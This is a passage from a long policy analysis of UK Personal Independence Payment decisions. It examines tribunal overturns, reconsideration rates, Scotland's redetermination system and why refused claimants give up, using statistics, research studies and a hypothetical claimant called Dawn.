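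Critics of the DWP say it could have obtained most of that evidence itself. The Justice Gap's *50,000 benefit decisions overturned without any new evidence* counts 50,000 successful PIP appeals that needed only evidence available to the DWP, and another 30,000 that rested on oral evidence the DWP could have obtained. Benefits and Work's *DWP lie exposed* similarly argues that oral evidence at a hearing isn't necessarily new. Both go somewhat beyond the data, because a judge who selects "cogent oral evidence" doesn't record whether the claimant had told the assessor the same thing, would have done so if asked, or had avoided the subject out of embarrassment.

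An experiment comes closer to an answer. In *Understanding tribunal decision-making*, Thomas and Genn (2013) had 66 tribunal panels decide the same appeal during their normal working day. The appeal was based on a real claim for disability living allowance (DLA) that a mother had made for her ten-year-old son, who had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. PIP was about to replace DLA for working-age adults. The DWP had refused the claim twice. The researchers picked a finely balanced case because the panels would all have decided an easy one the same way.

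Some panels read only the original papers, and 24% of them allowed the appeal. Others read the same papers and watched a film reconstructing the hearing, in which the mother answered questions, and 60% allowed it. A third group saw no film, but their papers included a letter from the mother with everything she had added at the hearing, such as the boy's medication, what he did at night and his violence towards her and his siblings. Of this group, 50% allowed the appeal.

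The difference between 24% and 50% bears directly on Prager's argument. The mother was describing her own son, and most of what she added was detail about ordinary family life that a better form or a short interview could have brought out. Thomas and Genn concluded that the claim form was inadequate for the DWP to make fair decisions. More than four in five panel members agreed to some degree that the DWP does not fully explore a claimant's case before deciding.

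The experiment can't show whether meeting a claimant matters beyond the information the meeting produces. Only 30 panels decided on paper, split between two versions of the file, so the gap between 50% and 60% could easily be due to chance. But panel members were about twice as likely to feel very confident after watching the film as after reading the fuller papers.

PIP differs from the benefit in the experiment because most claimants now speak to a health professional before the DWP decides. That conversation should bring out what a form misses. Still, the DWP's evidence pack of July 2026 describes applicants who are unclear how to complete the form accurately, and people with mental health problems who struggle to fit their experience to its questions. Many also believe, wrongly, that the DWP contacts their doctors. They therefore have no reason to send a doctor's letter, and may not learn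 until they prepare an appeal that the file contains no medical evidence.

An assessor's job is to find out what the claimant can do. If an assessor misses an important fact by not asking an obvious question, the assessment is defective, even if every sentence in the report is true. Limiting the tribunal to that report would prevent it from correcting the defect. That limit also isn't needed to stop people winning because their health has since got worse, because panels must already ignore later changes.

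Prager's point about incentives still holds and even strengthens this reply, since nobody at the DWP faces any consequence when an assessor fails to ask a question. Prager also accepts that many assessments are poor. In the year to April 2024, about 7,000 people whom the DWP had first awarded nothing went on to receive the enhanced rate of both components, 2,100 of them because the DWP conceded before a hearing. Prager prefers a narrow test but, when an existing award comes up for renewal, would let tribunals consider all the available evidence, including evidence that the original award was too generous.

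### How consistent are tribunals?

So far the panel's answer has served as the correct one. The same experiment shows how uncertain that answer can be. Among the panels that had read identical papers and watched an identical film, 60% allowed the appeal and 40% rejected it. The boy either met the legal test or he didn't, so a large minority of those panels, at least, reached the wrong result. (A case chosen to divide people exaggerates how often panels would disagree about ordinary ones.)

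The panels disagreed partly about which evidence to trust. The boy's school had reported no problems, and 80% of the members who rejected the appeal called the school's report important to their decision, compared with 41% of those who allowed it. Members who allowed it were also more likely to think that schools usually overestimate what a disabled child can do. Thomas and Genn found no significant link between members' decisions and their sex, age, income, ethnicity or religion, and doctors decided much as judges did.

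The Upper Tribunal regularly finds that panels have made legal errors. In *MAH v SSWP (PIP)* (2025), the judge criticised a panel for speculating about matters on which it had heard no evidence. In *MR v The Secretary of State for Work and Pension* (2024), a panel had doubted a man's credibility without meeting him. It had made an assumption about how far he must have walked across a supermarket car park before he had a disabled parking permit. The judge ruled that the panel should have arranged an oral hearing and let him respond.

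Outcomes also vary widely from place to place. Prager reports that claimants won 75% of social security hearings in Port Talbot in 2023–24 and 27% in Eastbourne. These figures cover all benefits, so a venue that hears more universal credit appeals will tend to have a lower overturn rate. But at recent national rates, a venue that heard only PIP appeals would differ from one that heard only universal credit appeals by 22 points, less than half the 48-point gap between Port Talbot and Eastbourne.

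Eastbourne may have had an unusual year, since its rate had been 79% three years before. The falls in the North East of England are harder to attribute to chance. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, the rate fell from 54% to 36% in Newcastle, from 65% to 33% in Sunderland and from 59% to 45% in Darlington. Panels there may have become stricter, claimants may have brought weaker appeals, or the DWP may have conceded more of the strong ones. Prager could not explain the differences, and proposes giving every assessor, official, panel member and venue an anonymous identification number so that analysts can look for the cause.

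Giving different panels the same case avoids the problem of different caseloads. When Thomas and Genn did this, members in Scotland were more inclined to reject the appeal on first reading than members in Wales and the South West, but the regions' final decisions were similar. Discussion seems to have helped narrow the gap. Over a fifth of members changed their minds, and 39% said they would or might have decided differently without their colleagues. The experiment didn't include the North East, so it doesn't show whether panels there are unusual.

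Judges who sit alone have no such check. In the American disability system, a single judge normally hears the appeal, and hearing offices generally assign cases in rotation, so judges in the same office should receive similar cases. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied decisions made between 2007 and 2015. It estimated in 2017 that a typical claimant's chance of an award could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge, after accounting for many differences between claimants and offices. A reversal may therefore depend as much on the judge as on the first decision.

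### Paper hearings and representation

At the time of the experiment, claimants won 46% of DLA appeals after an oral hearing and 18% of those decided on paper. A similar gap appeared in the experiment, where every panel had the same case, so most of the gap in real appeals seems to come from what panels learn at hearings rather than from people with good cases being more willing to attend.

Northern Ireland has figures by type of hearing and by representation. The table uses outcomes that Law Centre NI, a legal charity, published for PIP appeals between April 2025 and March 2026. The percentages exclude adjournments and withdrawals.

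| PIP appeals in Northern Ireland | Allowed | Disallowed | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral hearing | 1,046 | 526 | 67% |
| Decided on paper | 87 | 119 | 42% |
| Representative at the hearing | 745 | 286 | 72% |
| Representative involved but not at the hearing | 116 | 98 | 54% |
| No representative | 272 | 261 | 51% |

Claimants whose representative did not attend did little better than those who had none. Some of the advantage of having a representative present comes from having an oral hearing, because the other two groups include people whose appeals the panel decided on paper. If all 206 paper cases belong to those two groups, removing them raises the groups' combined success rate from 52% to 56%, which is still about 16 points below the rate for claimants whose representative attended.

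Good representatives might cause that gap by drawing out facts and directing the panel to the right descriptor. They may also take on stronger cases, since an advice charity with a long waiting list has good reason to spend its time on appeals it expects to win. Nobody assigned representatives to these claimants at random, so we can't separate the two explanations from these figures.

If representatives help panels find the truth, some of the people who lost without one had good cases, and the tribunal has left wrong decisions standing. That would make its rulings a less reliable test of whether the assessor was right. If representatives mostly choose strong cases, the tribunal may be treating represented and unrepresented people equally well.

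### How far do assessors agree with each other?

Tribunals look less erratic when compared with the professionals whose work they review, who also disagree with each other. *Inter-rater agreement in evaluation of disability*, a 2017 systematic review in the BMJ by Barth and colleagues, covers 23 studies in which different professionals judged the same people's capacity for work. Researchers usually score such agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The median score was 0.45 in the 16 studies set in real insurance systems, where assessors had to apply legal criteria, and 0.76 in the seven research studies. Agreement was better when assessors followed a standard instrument.

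PIP's fixed list of descriptors is a kind of standard instrument, which should help assessors agree. But the review concerned capacity for work, which PIP doesn't measure, and two assessors using the same descriptor can still disagree about what counts as an acceptable standard of cooking.

This sort of disagreement can produce a high overturn rate even when assessors are careful. Suppose 100 claims are so finely balanced that half of all competent assessors would allow each one. The DWP allows 50 and refuses 50, and all 50 refused claimants appeal. If panels are as divided as assessors, they will overturn about 25 of the refusals. They would also have refused about 25 of the claims that the DWP allowed, but those claimants have no reason to appeal, so the appeal statistics include only the disagreements that favour claimants.

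The overturn rate is higher for stronger claims. If two thirds of assessors would allow a claim, and panels divide in the same way, the tribunal will overturn two thirds of the refusals. This matches the actual PIP rate, but it doesn't show that chance disagreement is the explanation, because assessors who all misread one descriptor in the same way could produce the same figure. The explanation hardly matters to the people refused, many of whom qualified for money they didn't get. The DWP needs to know it, though, because retraining an assessor whose judgement was within the normal range will achieve very little.

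### What audits of assessors measure

The DWP also judges assessors outside the tribunal, by having auditors check a sample of their reports against a contractual standard. The auditors may work for the assessment company or the DWP. The results have often been poor. According to the National Audit Office's *Contracted-out health and disability assessments* (2016), the companies met only 13% of their targets for the quality of PIP and ESA reports in the year to August 2015. The DWP at first expected no more than 4% of sampled PIP reports to fall below standard, and later no more than 3%, but in Capita's worst months more than half did.

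A second measure from the same period looks far better. The DWP returns a report to the company if it can't use it to make a decision, and even at Capita's worst, fewer than 4% of its reports were returned. Both results can be right because they measure different faults. An auditor could mark a report below standard for spelling, grammar or too many abbreviations, which wouldn't necessarily stop a case manager from using it. The companies also did the PIP quality audits themselves, with no independent check, and Capita questioned whether the results were comparable between companies.

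Parliamentary committees also criticised the contractors. Wired-Gov's *Assessments system still failing claimants and taxpayers* (2016) summarises the Public Accounts Committee's findings, which included "particular concerns" about the quality of assessments and unacceptable differences between regions. Two years later the Commons Work and Pensions Committee, after hearing from thousands of claimants, reported that none of the contractors had ever met its quality targets and that those targets were low. Auditors at that time graded each PIP report as acceptable, acceptable with something for the assessor to learn, acceptable once amended, or unacceptable. In May 2025 the minister Andrew Western told MPs that the DWP closely monitors its assessment suppliers, according to Westminster Brief's *Personal Independence Payment Assessments* (2025).

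Close monitoring would probably not have helped Dawn. An auditor reading her report would find that the assessor had covered all twelve activities and given a reason for each descriptor. The four-point score for journeys fits her form, and nothing else on the file contradicts it. The auditor would therefore pass the report, just as the case manager accepted it.

Her sister appears nowhere in the file, so even a careful reader can't tell that she is missing. An auditor might notice that the assessor didn't record whether Dawn goes out alone, but only if they were looking for that gap. When the tribunal overturns the decision, the judge will probably record "cogent oral evidence". The bad assessment will then appear in the statistics as an acceptable report and as a claimant who gave convincing evidence, and neither entry will show that the assessor did anything wrong.

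Conversely, a report full of misspellings and unexplained abbreviations may fail its audit even though the assessor asked every useful question and recommended the right award. A company could therefore improve its grades by training assessors to write more clearly, without changing the number of wrong decisions.

An auditor would need to know what the claimant and assessor said to each other. The Work and Pensions Committee wanted the DWP to record assessments by default, and Prager notes that the government has since said it intends to record all of them. An auditor with a recording of Dawn's phone call could hear her mention the shop and the assessor move on to the next activity.

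## Does a second look by the same agency correct mistakes?

The DWP audits only a sample of assessors' reports, but it will look again at any decision if the claimant asks. It looked again at Dawn's when she asked, and refused her a second time.

Before 2013 she could have appealed straight to the tribunal, and the DWP would normally have reviewed its decision while preparing its case. Parliament then allowed ministers to require this review before any appeal. The requirement, called mandatory reconsideration, applied to PIP from its launch in April 2013 and to most other benefits from that October. *Decision Making and Mandatory Reconsideration* (2016), a study by the Social Security Advisory Committee, the government's independent advisers on benefits, gives the aims as resolving disputes earlier and reducing demand on tribunals. In 2013/14 appeals cost the DWP alone nearly £70 million.

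A review that corrects mistakes serves both aims, but demand on tribunals also falls when people whose reconsideration fails give up.

The official who reviews Dawn's claim has her form, the assessor's report and a short letter in which she says her anxiety is much worse than the report suggests. According to the Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review*, which compares PIP with its Scottish replacement, officials at this stage rely on the original assessment. Dawn's letter doesn't mention her sister, because she doesn't know her sister is relevant. The form and the report are still consistent, so even a conscientious official could refuse the claim.

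### Why one count gives 28% and another 16%

According to the DWP, officials completed 1.4 million PIP reconsiderations between May 2021 and April 2026 and changed the award in 28% of them. The rate was 16% for reconsiderations of initial decisions that followed an assessment. Both figures exclude requests that claimants withdrew.

The 28% covers more kinds of decision, including award reviews and claims the DWP turned down before completing an assessment, often because the form didn't arrive in time. Challenges to award reviews that involved an assessment also succeed 28% of the time.

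A rough subtraction shows how much these early refusals raise the average. Claimants requested about a million reconsiderations of decisions that followed an assessment, and officials changed about a fifth of them, or 200,000. But 28% of 1.4 million is about 390,000. That leaves 190,000 changes among the other 400,000 reconsiderations, a success rate of nearly half. (The two counts cover slightly different dates, so this is only an approximation.)

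The DWP can easily reverse a refusal over a missing form without reassessing how well the claimant cooks or walks, because the form may have turned up or the claimant may have had a good reason for the delay. The overall change rate jumped in July 2021, which the DWP attributes mainly to many challenges from people refused for not returning the form. The 16% figure is therefore the better guide to how often the DWP changes its assessment of a new claim.

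Of the completed reconsiderations of initial decisions made in October to December 2025, 16% changed the award, up five percentage points on the same quarter a year earlier. Reviewers may be checking more carefully, but first decisions have also become stricter. The share of assessed new claims that led to an award fell from 50% in the quarter to April 2025 to 44% in the quarter to April 2026. If the DWP refuses more people close to the threshold, reviewers will find more decisions to change even if they check no more carefully than before.

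A changed award can still be wrong. The Scottish Commission on Social Security cites a 2019 survey by the MS Society, a charity for people with multiple sclerosis, in which 30% of respondents who asked for a reconsideration got a higher award. Of those, 40% then appealed and got more, either from the tribunal or from the DWP before the hearing. The official statistics would count these reconsiderations as changes, although the DWP had corrected only part of the mistake.

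### What happened when officials contacted claimants

In 2019 the DWP began contacting claimants during reconsideration, where it thought this appropriate, to collect more oral or written evidence. The share of reconsiderations that changed the award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. Claimants requested about 27,000 reconsiderations a month in that year's busiest quarter, and at that volume a 16-point rise would mean roughly 4,000 more changed awards a month.

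This is close to a natural experiment comparing rereading a file with adding to it. The rules and the department making the decisions stayed the same, but officials could now ask about what the file left out. An official calling Dawn might have asked only "Does anyone go to the shop with you?", and her answer would have been worth eight more points.

Two earlier findings support this. Thomas and Genn's panels were about twice as likely to allow the appeal on paper once the file included what the mother had said at the hearing. After 2019, the number of PIP decisions that tribunals overturned because of oral evidence fell sharply, though the pandemic also disrupted hearings.

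The size of the effect is less certain. January 2019 was a low starting point. The rate in mid-2018 was close to the latest quarter's 26%, and measured from mid-2018, the rise is nearer 13 points than 16. The DWP also describes a gradual upward trend before the pandemic, and the mix of cases may have shifted during the year. Because the DWP changed its approach for everyone, there is no comparison group of similar claimants handled the old way.

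Officials may also have become more generous. A manager who tells staff to find more evidence implies that changing a decision is acceptable, and some staff may have allowed doubtful claims they would once have refused. The change rate counts those awards along with real corrections.

The improvement didn't last. The rate spiked in April 2020 and then resumed its gradual rise, but it fell between mid-2021 and mid-2022 and has stayed near its mid-2018 level since.

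The fall may mean that first decisions have improved. Ministers have said that the DWP also adopted the new approach for those decisions. If officials now ask for missing information before they refuse a claim, reconsideration has fewer mistakes to correct. Another possibility is that reviewers call fewer claimants, or ask them less. The DWP could investigate by comparing how often decisions change at reconsideration when an official spoke to the claimant and when no one did.

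Officials have been under pressure to work quickly. They cleared 91,000 reconsiderations in the quarter to April 2026, 42% more than a year earlier, and the median wait fell from about 79 days to 43 in a single quarter. In December 2026 the minister Stephen Timms told the UK Parliament that 71,000 PIP reconsiderations were outstanding in October, about as many as claimants request in three months. Phoning a claimant takes longer than rereading a file, so pressure to clear the backlog could easily reduce the number of calls.

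### The 80% target

In 2017, in response to a freedom of information request, the DWP disclosed that, as one measure of reconsideration, it expected officials to uphold 80% of original decisions. In the year to March 2017, they upheld 87.5%. Critics saw this as a quota for rejecting claimants. The DWP said it used the figure to check the quality of first decisions, and it later dropped the measure.

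As the DWP explains, a high figure could be a sign of good work, because reviewers will find little to change if first decisions are good. But the figure also rises when reviewers overlook mistakes, and a manager who needs to raise it this quarter can do so much faster that way than by improving first decisions.

Officials were already upholding well over 80% of decisions, so nobody had to reject a good case to meet the target. Any harm would have come from teaching offices to see a changed decision as a failure. It is hard to know how far individual officials came to think this way, because the target applied everywhere at once.

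The 2019 figures show the problem with a target for upholding decisions. In December 2019, reviewers changed 39% of PIP awards and upheld the other 61%. That was probably one of the best months PIP claimants had ever had at this stage, but it would have been a very bad month under the old target.

### Concessions after an appeal

If a claimant appeals, the DWP has to send the tribunal a written response, and an official preparing it may decide that the claimant is right. The DWP can then change its decision in the claimant's favour, and the appeal lapses.

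The DWP concedes surprisingly many appeals at this stage, given that it has already reconsidered every one of these cases. For initial decisions made between 2021 and 2025, reconsideration changed 16% of awards, and the DWP then conceded 19% of the appeals. For award reviews, the figures are 28% and 45%. Concessions are common partly because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, many send new evidence, and officials know that a panel will soon examine the decision. Even so, the DWP would have fewer appeals to concede if reconsideration worked well.

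The DWP conceded 37% of appeals against initial decisions in 2020–21, but only 17% in 2024–25. For award reviews, the share fell from 60% to 45% over the same period. The 2020–21 peak came soon after the DWP began contacting claimants for evidence, and during the pandemic, when hearings were hard to arrange and both sides had good reason to avoid them.

The DWP may now be contesting cases it would once have conceded, but that can't fully explain the fall. Suppose that 37 of every 100 appeals lapse and claimants win 67% of the other 63, which is 42 wins. If the DWP now takes 20 of the conceded cases to a hearing and loses them all, claimants win 62 of 83 hearings, and the overturn rate rises to 75%. The actual rate has stayed at about two thirds, so either the appeals have become weaker on average or the panels have become stricter.

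The DWP made some of its concessions at the peak by telephoning people who were waiting for a hearing and offering them an award. Claimants and their advisers complained that the offers were too low and that officials pressed for a quick answer.

Suppose an official rings Dawn a month before her hearing and offers ten points for journeys, which would give her the standard rate of the mobility component straight away. The right answer is twelve points, which would bring the enhanced rate, but Dawn doesn't know that. If she refuses, she has to wait for a panel that might give her the twelve points or nothing. If she accepts, her appeal lapses, and she would have to bring another one to get the rest. The statistics would then record a decision changed in her favour.

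The Public Law Project, a legal charity, supported a court challenge to these calls, and in 2021 the DWP revised its guidance to staff on how to make them. A call before a hearing can still save Dawn months of worry if the official has concluded that twelve points is correct and tells her at once. It becomes a problem when the official treats it as a negotiation, because the rules entitle her to a particular award and she cannot judge what it is.

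### A fresh decision in Scotland

Scotland began replacing PIP with Adult Disability Payment in 2022. The new benefit uses much the same points and activities, but Social Security Scotland, the agency that runs it, handles challenges differently. A claimant asks for a redetermination, in which the agency decides the application again as if it were new. The Scottish Commission on Social Security explains how this differs from reconsideration.

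| | PIP reconsideration | Scottish redetermination |
|---|---|---|
| The official's task | Review the decision, relying on the original assessment | Make a new decision, as if on a new application |
| Time to ask | One month, or later with a good reason | 42 days, or up to a year for a late request |
| Time limit for the agency | None | 56 days, after which the claimant can appeal at once |
| Support while challenging a cut | None | Short-term Assistance |
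| Result | 28% changed the award (November 2020 to October 2025) | 49% favoured the claimant (March 2022 to October 2025) |

In both systems the official can also reduce the award or remove it.

The 49% is weaker evidence for deciding afresh than it looks, because the gap has narrowed. In each of the eight months to October 2025, between 54% and 56% of redeterminations went against the claimant, so no more than 46% succeeded.

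Selection could explain some of the remaining difference. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank, calculated in 2025 that 16% of Scottish claimants had asked for a redetermination, while 32% of PIP claimants had asked for a reconsideration at the same stage after PIP's introduction. If the smaller share of Scottish claimants who challenge their decisions are those with the strongest cases, they would succeed more often even with identical reviewers.

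Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all decisions that the second look changes. In Scotland, 49% of 16% is about 8%. For PIP, 28% of roughly a third is about 9%, but this overstates the rate for initial decisions because it also counts challenges to award reviews. For initial decisions after an assessment, 16% of 20% is about 3%, which leaves out the easily reversed early refusals. Scotland's second look therefore changes either about the same share of decisions as the DWP's or more than twice the share, depending on the PIP figure used.

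Better Scottish data would help answer this question. Social Security Scotland has stopped publishing redeterminations as a share of decisions because its calculation method had become unreliable. In *Social Security Scotland* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request, the Scottish Government declined to say how many refused applications later led to an award, because staff would have had to check every case by hand. A new decision also doesn't always end the dispute. Citizens Advice Scotland's *Insights into Adult Disability Payment* (2026) reports that more than 1,300 people sought its help with appeals in one quarter, 13% more than a year earlier.

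Claimants' accounts suggest that the practice varies a good deal. In the agency's survey, 48% rated the redetermination process good or very good, and 31% rated it poor or very poor. One satisfied claimant described a call from an official who had read the form closely and asked about difficulties the claimant had stopped noticing, some of which earned points. Another claimant, quoted in an independent review of the benefit, believed the official had read none of the evidence. Both had a legal right to a completely new decision, but only the first seems to have had the case investigated again.

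### Abolish reconsideration or move it?

In 2021, JUSTICE proposed abolishing reconsideration as a separate step. The DWP would instead review Dawn's claim after she appealed. If it didn't give her what she asked for, the case would go to the tribunal without her having to do anything more. The DWP could still correct the mistake, and Dawn would have to challenge it only once.

The main objection to JUSTICE's plan is that it would increase the tribunal's workload. Over five years, claimants asked the DWP to reconsider about a million PIP decisions that followed an assessment, but lodged only about 350,000 appeals. If everyone who now asks for a reconsideration appealed instead, and the DWP's review satisfied a fifth of them, the tribunal would have more than twice as many PIP cases when its backlog is already growing quickly. A successful reconsideration takes weeks, while social security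 appeals take most of a year, so the plan would also delay corrections unless the DWP reviewed new appeals promptly.

The workload is also an argument for the plan. If the tribunal copes now only because people with good cases give up after a failed reconsideration, its workload is kept down by people going without benefits they would probably have won on appeal.

In a report for Policy Exchange, Prager proposes keeping reconsideration but moving it to the Ministry of Justice. Officials there would have no reason to protect the DWP's record, and might be less inclined to trust assessors whose reports the DWP relies on every day. But the move might also create a bias towards claimants because, by Prager's account, the Ministry of Justice pays for hearings and the Treasury pays for awards. The ministry would save money whenever its reviewers satisfied a claimant, whether or not the claimant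 qualified.

In its evidence to the Timms Review, Citizens Advice asks more simply for a reformed reconsideration that corrects more wrong decisions earlier. The strongest evidence since 2013 on how to do that is for looking for new facts, because the share of decisions changed rose most when officials did so. An official at the Ministry of Justice who read Dawn's file without ringing her would refuse her claim just as the DWP did.

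Reviewers also need to be free to depart from the first result, as they are under Scotland's rule. Claimants there do somewhat better, but fewer of them ask for a second look, and the rule came with longer time limits and financial support, so its separate effect is unknown. The argument against a target for upholding decisions is based on reasoning about incentives, because nobody measured the effect of the 80% figure. Managers who want a number to watch could count how often reviewers speak to the claimant before deciding, which at least doesn't improve when a reviewer misses a mistake.

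## Who gives up before a tribunal hears the case?

Most people the DWP turns down never ask for a reconsideration, so an official who phones claimants at that stage cannot help them. Between January 2021 and December 2025, the DWP refused about 1.7 million new PIP claims after an assessment. Claimants asked it to reconsider 710,000 initial decisions from those years, but some of them already had an award and wanted a higher one. So at least 950,000 people, or 57% of those refused, did not ask for a reconsideration.

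The next large group gives up after reconsideration. Officials left about 590,000 of these decisions unchanged, and claimants lodged roughly 240,000 appeals, so at least 350,000 people went no further. Many of the people who stopped at these two points had no case. The counts don't show who did have one, but research on why people stop gives some clues.

### Not seeing the mistake

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes three steps in a dispute before any official hears of it. A person recognises that something has harmed them (naming), holds someone else responsible (blaming), and asks for a remedy (claiming). In one example, shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when the workers came to see their breathlessness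 as a problem.

Dawn knows that the DWP has refused her, but the refusal wrongs her only if she qualified, and she can't easily tell from the letter whether she did. To see the mistake, she has to find the twelve-point descriptor for journeys and realise that it describes her walks with her sister. If she decides instead that she isn't disabled enough, she will be disappointed but won't blame anyone.

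Few claimants know enough to make that check. For *Personal Independence Payment Claimant Research* (Barry, Blake and colleagues, 2018), the polling company Ipsos MORI surveyed claimants on the DWP's behalf. When the decision letter arrived, only 25% knew a great deal or a fair amount about why a person might ask for a reconsideration, and only 23% knew that much about how to ask for one.

Felstiner and colleagues believed that most potential disputes disappear at these early steps. They concluded that waiving court fees or providing lawyers helps people who have already named, blamed and claimed, and may increase inequality if education and social position affect who gets that far. A free tribunal representative would not help Dawn, for example, if she believed the letter and never appealed.

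### Not asking for a reconsideration

DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026) reports interviews with 37 claimants, of whom 17 had asked for a reconsideration and 20 had not. Some had applied online and others by the usual route, which starts with a telephone call. The researchers chose people with no award or a lower one and left out those on the enhanced rate. Interviews with 37 people can show a range of reasons but not how common each one is. The researchers also didn't ask about appeals or find out how the reconsiderations ended.

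Some who hadn't asked were content with their award or had never expected to qualify. Others were worn out by the application or thought the DWP wouldn't change its decision. One expected challenging to be harder than applying: "If you challenge something, it's a fight." Another couldn't remember anything in the letter about a right to challenge.

Most of those who did ask disagreed with their points, especially if they had scored none, or felt that the letter left out what they had told the assessor. A few were angry. One wrote to the DWP to vent and was ready to accept the same decision again. Anger and tiredness don't reliably show who qualifies, so some people with weak cases will go on and some with strong ones will stop.

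*Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) sorts the obstacles people meet in dealing with the state into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Learning costs include finding out that reconsideration exists and what earns points. Compliance costs are time and paperwork. One claimant in the DWP's research spent about an hour and three quarters on the telephone trying to reach an adviser, and another had to go into work while ill to print the form. Psychological costs are the feelings the process provokes. Claimants with anxiety found it stressful to register a challenge by telephone, so the condition they were claiming for also made it harder to challenge the refusal.

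The claimant on hold and the one at the printer both submitted their requests. People who hung up after an hour are harder for researchers to find, and even harder to count.

*Administrative burden*, an earlier article on the same three costs, argues that governments often set the level of burden deliberately. The government certainly chose to introduce mandatory reconsideration, but that doesn't show that anyone wanted people with good cases to drop out.

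Some people ask for a reconsideration and never get one. *'Mandatory Reconsideration' in 2024* (2024), a briefing by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, describes how this happened with attendance allowance, the main disability benefit for people over state pension age. DWP guidance from April 2023 told staff to respond to requests first with an "explanation call". The official generally repeats the reasons for the decision and asks whether the claimant will now accept it. If the claimant agrees, the official closes the matter, usually without sending anything in writing or mentioning the right of appeal.

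The DWP also used to maintain that claimants had no right of appeal if it rejected their late request for reconsideration. In 2017 the Upper Tribunal ruled that anyone who asks within 13 months of the decision can still appeal to a tribunal, as Garden Court North Chambers' *Late Mandatory Reconsideration Scheme ruled unlawful* (2017) reports. The government had argued that these claimants could use judicial review, a court challenge to the lawfulness of an official decision. The judges observed that the DWP had made more than 1.5 million reconsideration decisions since 2013, and that no claimant had managed to bring such a challenge. The lack of challenges does not show that everyone whose late request failed was satisfied.

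In homelessness law, too, a person whom a council refuses to help can't appeal without first asking the council to review its decision. Cowan, in *Homelessness internal reviews*, adds that an appellant who left a point out of the review can't raise it later. Cowan and Simon Halliday's book on these reviews, *The Appeal of Internal Review* (2003), treats the failure of disputes to emerge as a subject in its own right. *Homeless Applicants with Dissatisfactory Decisions* (2020) points to the imbalance of power between applicant and council, the applicant's vulnerability and luck in finding advice, and the routes open in practice. That imbalance may be worse than Dawn's, because a homeless person may need the council they are accusing of a mistake to give them somewhere to sleep.

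Challenges to PIP decisions are better recorded than challenges to homelessness decisions in Wales. In Housing Law Wales' *Homelessness internal reviews and appeals* (2025), Cowan doubts that anyone records how many homeless applicants there request a review, how many succeed, or how many of those who fail go on to appeal.

### Stopping after a failed reconsideration

According to JUSTICE, 780,000 PIP claimants had their awards left unchanged at reconsideration between April 2013 and September 2020, and 360,000 of them (46%) appealed. The share seems to have changed little since. The DWP's figures for decisions made from 2021 to 2025, including award reviews, imply about 43%, assuming everyone who appealed had an award left unchanged at reconsideration. CPAG's figure for July 2018 to June 2023 is lower, at 35%, but its denominator includes people whose reconsideration succeeded.

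Barry and colleagues asked people whose award hadn't gone up after reconsideration why they didn't appeal. The most common reason, given by 37%, was that appealing would be too stressful. A fifth said they were too unwell, and a fifth said they didn't expect the award to change.

Some claimants also gave up because they lacked help. They told the interviewers that they had wanted to appeal but couldn't face it alone. They saw the hearing as close to a court summons, and felt an appeal was worth making only if they could do it properly. These were usually the most vulnerable claimants, such as people with learning disabilities or cognitive impairments, who had struggled with the whole claim.

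Help has become harder to find. CPAG notes that most claimants have no specialist adviser and that legal aid doesn't pay for early advice on benefits. University of Bristol Law School's *The importance of the advice sector* describes agencies that have lost council and legal aid funding and are replacing face-to-face advice with telephone and online services. These services are a poor substitute for claimants who, as the interviewers found, needed someone to go through the letter with them in person, point by point. Nobody seems to have measured how many PIP appeals the cuts have prevented.

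The reconsideration letter may also discourage people from appealing. In May 2022 the DWP began sending some PIP claimants letters that gave their points and general information about the benefit but no reasons specific to their case, and it extended the practice a year later. It told CPAG that the first decision letter already contained detailed reasons and that a shorter letter would be easier to understand. But the first letter can't explain what an official made of evidence that arrived afterwards. If Dawn received one of these shorter letters, she would get no answer to her argument that her anxiety was worse than the report suggested, and she would have no way to judge whether a panel might take it more seriously.

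A letter like that can discourage some people from appealing and prompt others to appeal. Even before the change, claimants complained that the two letters were nearly identical. Some appealed because they thought nobody had looked at their case properly. One who didn't appeal said, "they just read my letter and still said no, what's the point".

### Accepting part of the money

Claimants who have some award after reconsideration are less likely to appeal. In the survey by Barry and colleagues, 35% of them appealed, compared with 50% of those with no award. Many of those with some award presumably had what they were entitled to. Others may have settled for less, including one interviewee who had been awarded the standard rate of both components and couldn't face gathering more evidence.

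Claimants face the same choice again if the DWP makes an offer after they appeal. Benefits and Work's *Should you think of a PIP appeal as having three stages* reports that 30,200 people who had no award when they appealed got one through a lapsed appeal in the four years to April 2022. About half received the enhanced rate of at least one component, and the rest only standard rates. At 2026/27 rates, Dawn would get £30.30 a week from the ten-point offer imagined earlier and £80 from the twelve points she deserves.

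Fear of losing an existing award also stops people from appealing, though Dawn has no award to lose. CPAG's *Before you appeal a PIP decision* warns claimants about the risks of a challenge. The standard rate for daily living is £76.70 a week and the enhanced rate is £114.60, so a claimant on the standard rate who appeals could gain £37.90 a week, or lose £76.70 if the panel removes the award. To gain on average, they must be more than twice as likely to win the enhanced rate as to lose their award. A claimant on the standard rate for mobility could gain £49.70 or lose £30.30, which is a much better gamble.

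The risk therefore discourages some seriously disabled people whose awards are too low, but not people who have no award to lose. It probably accounts for a small share of the people who stop. In the 2018 survey, 5% of those who didn't ask for a reconsideration said they feared a lower award. Only 30% of claimants knew much about the possibility that an award could go down, so many others may have taken the risk without realising it.

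### Withdrawing during the wait

Social security appeals that ended in April to June 2026 took an average of 37 weeks, three weeks longer than a year earlier. The wait is likely to lengthen, because the tribunal received 46,000 cases in those three months and closed 31,000, according to the *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*. At that rate, it would need about a year to clear the cases already open, even if no more arrived.

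While waiting for the tribunal, the claimant has to live without the disputed money, keep the papers in order and think about the hearing. A long wait also makes a low offer more tempting.

The headline figures don't show how many people give up at this point. In the same quarter, 35% of disposals happened without a hearing, but that figure includes appeals the DWP conceded and leaves out claimants who withdrew on the day of the hearing. A claimant may also withdraw for a good reason, for example because an adviser explained that the case is hopeless.

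### Are some groups more likely to stop?

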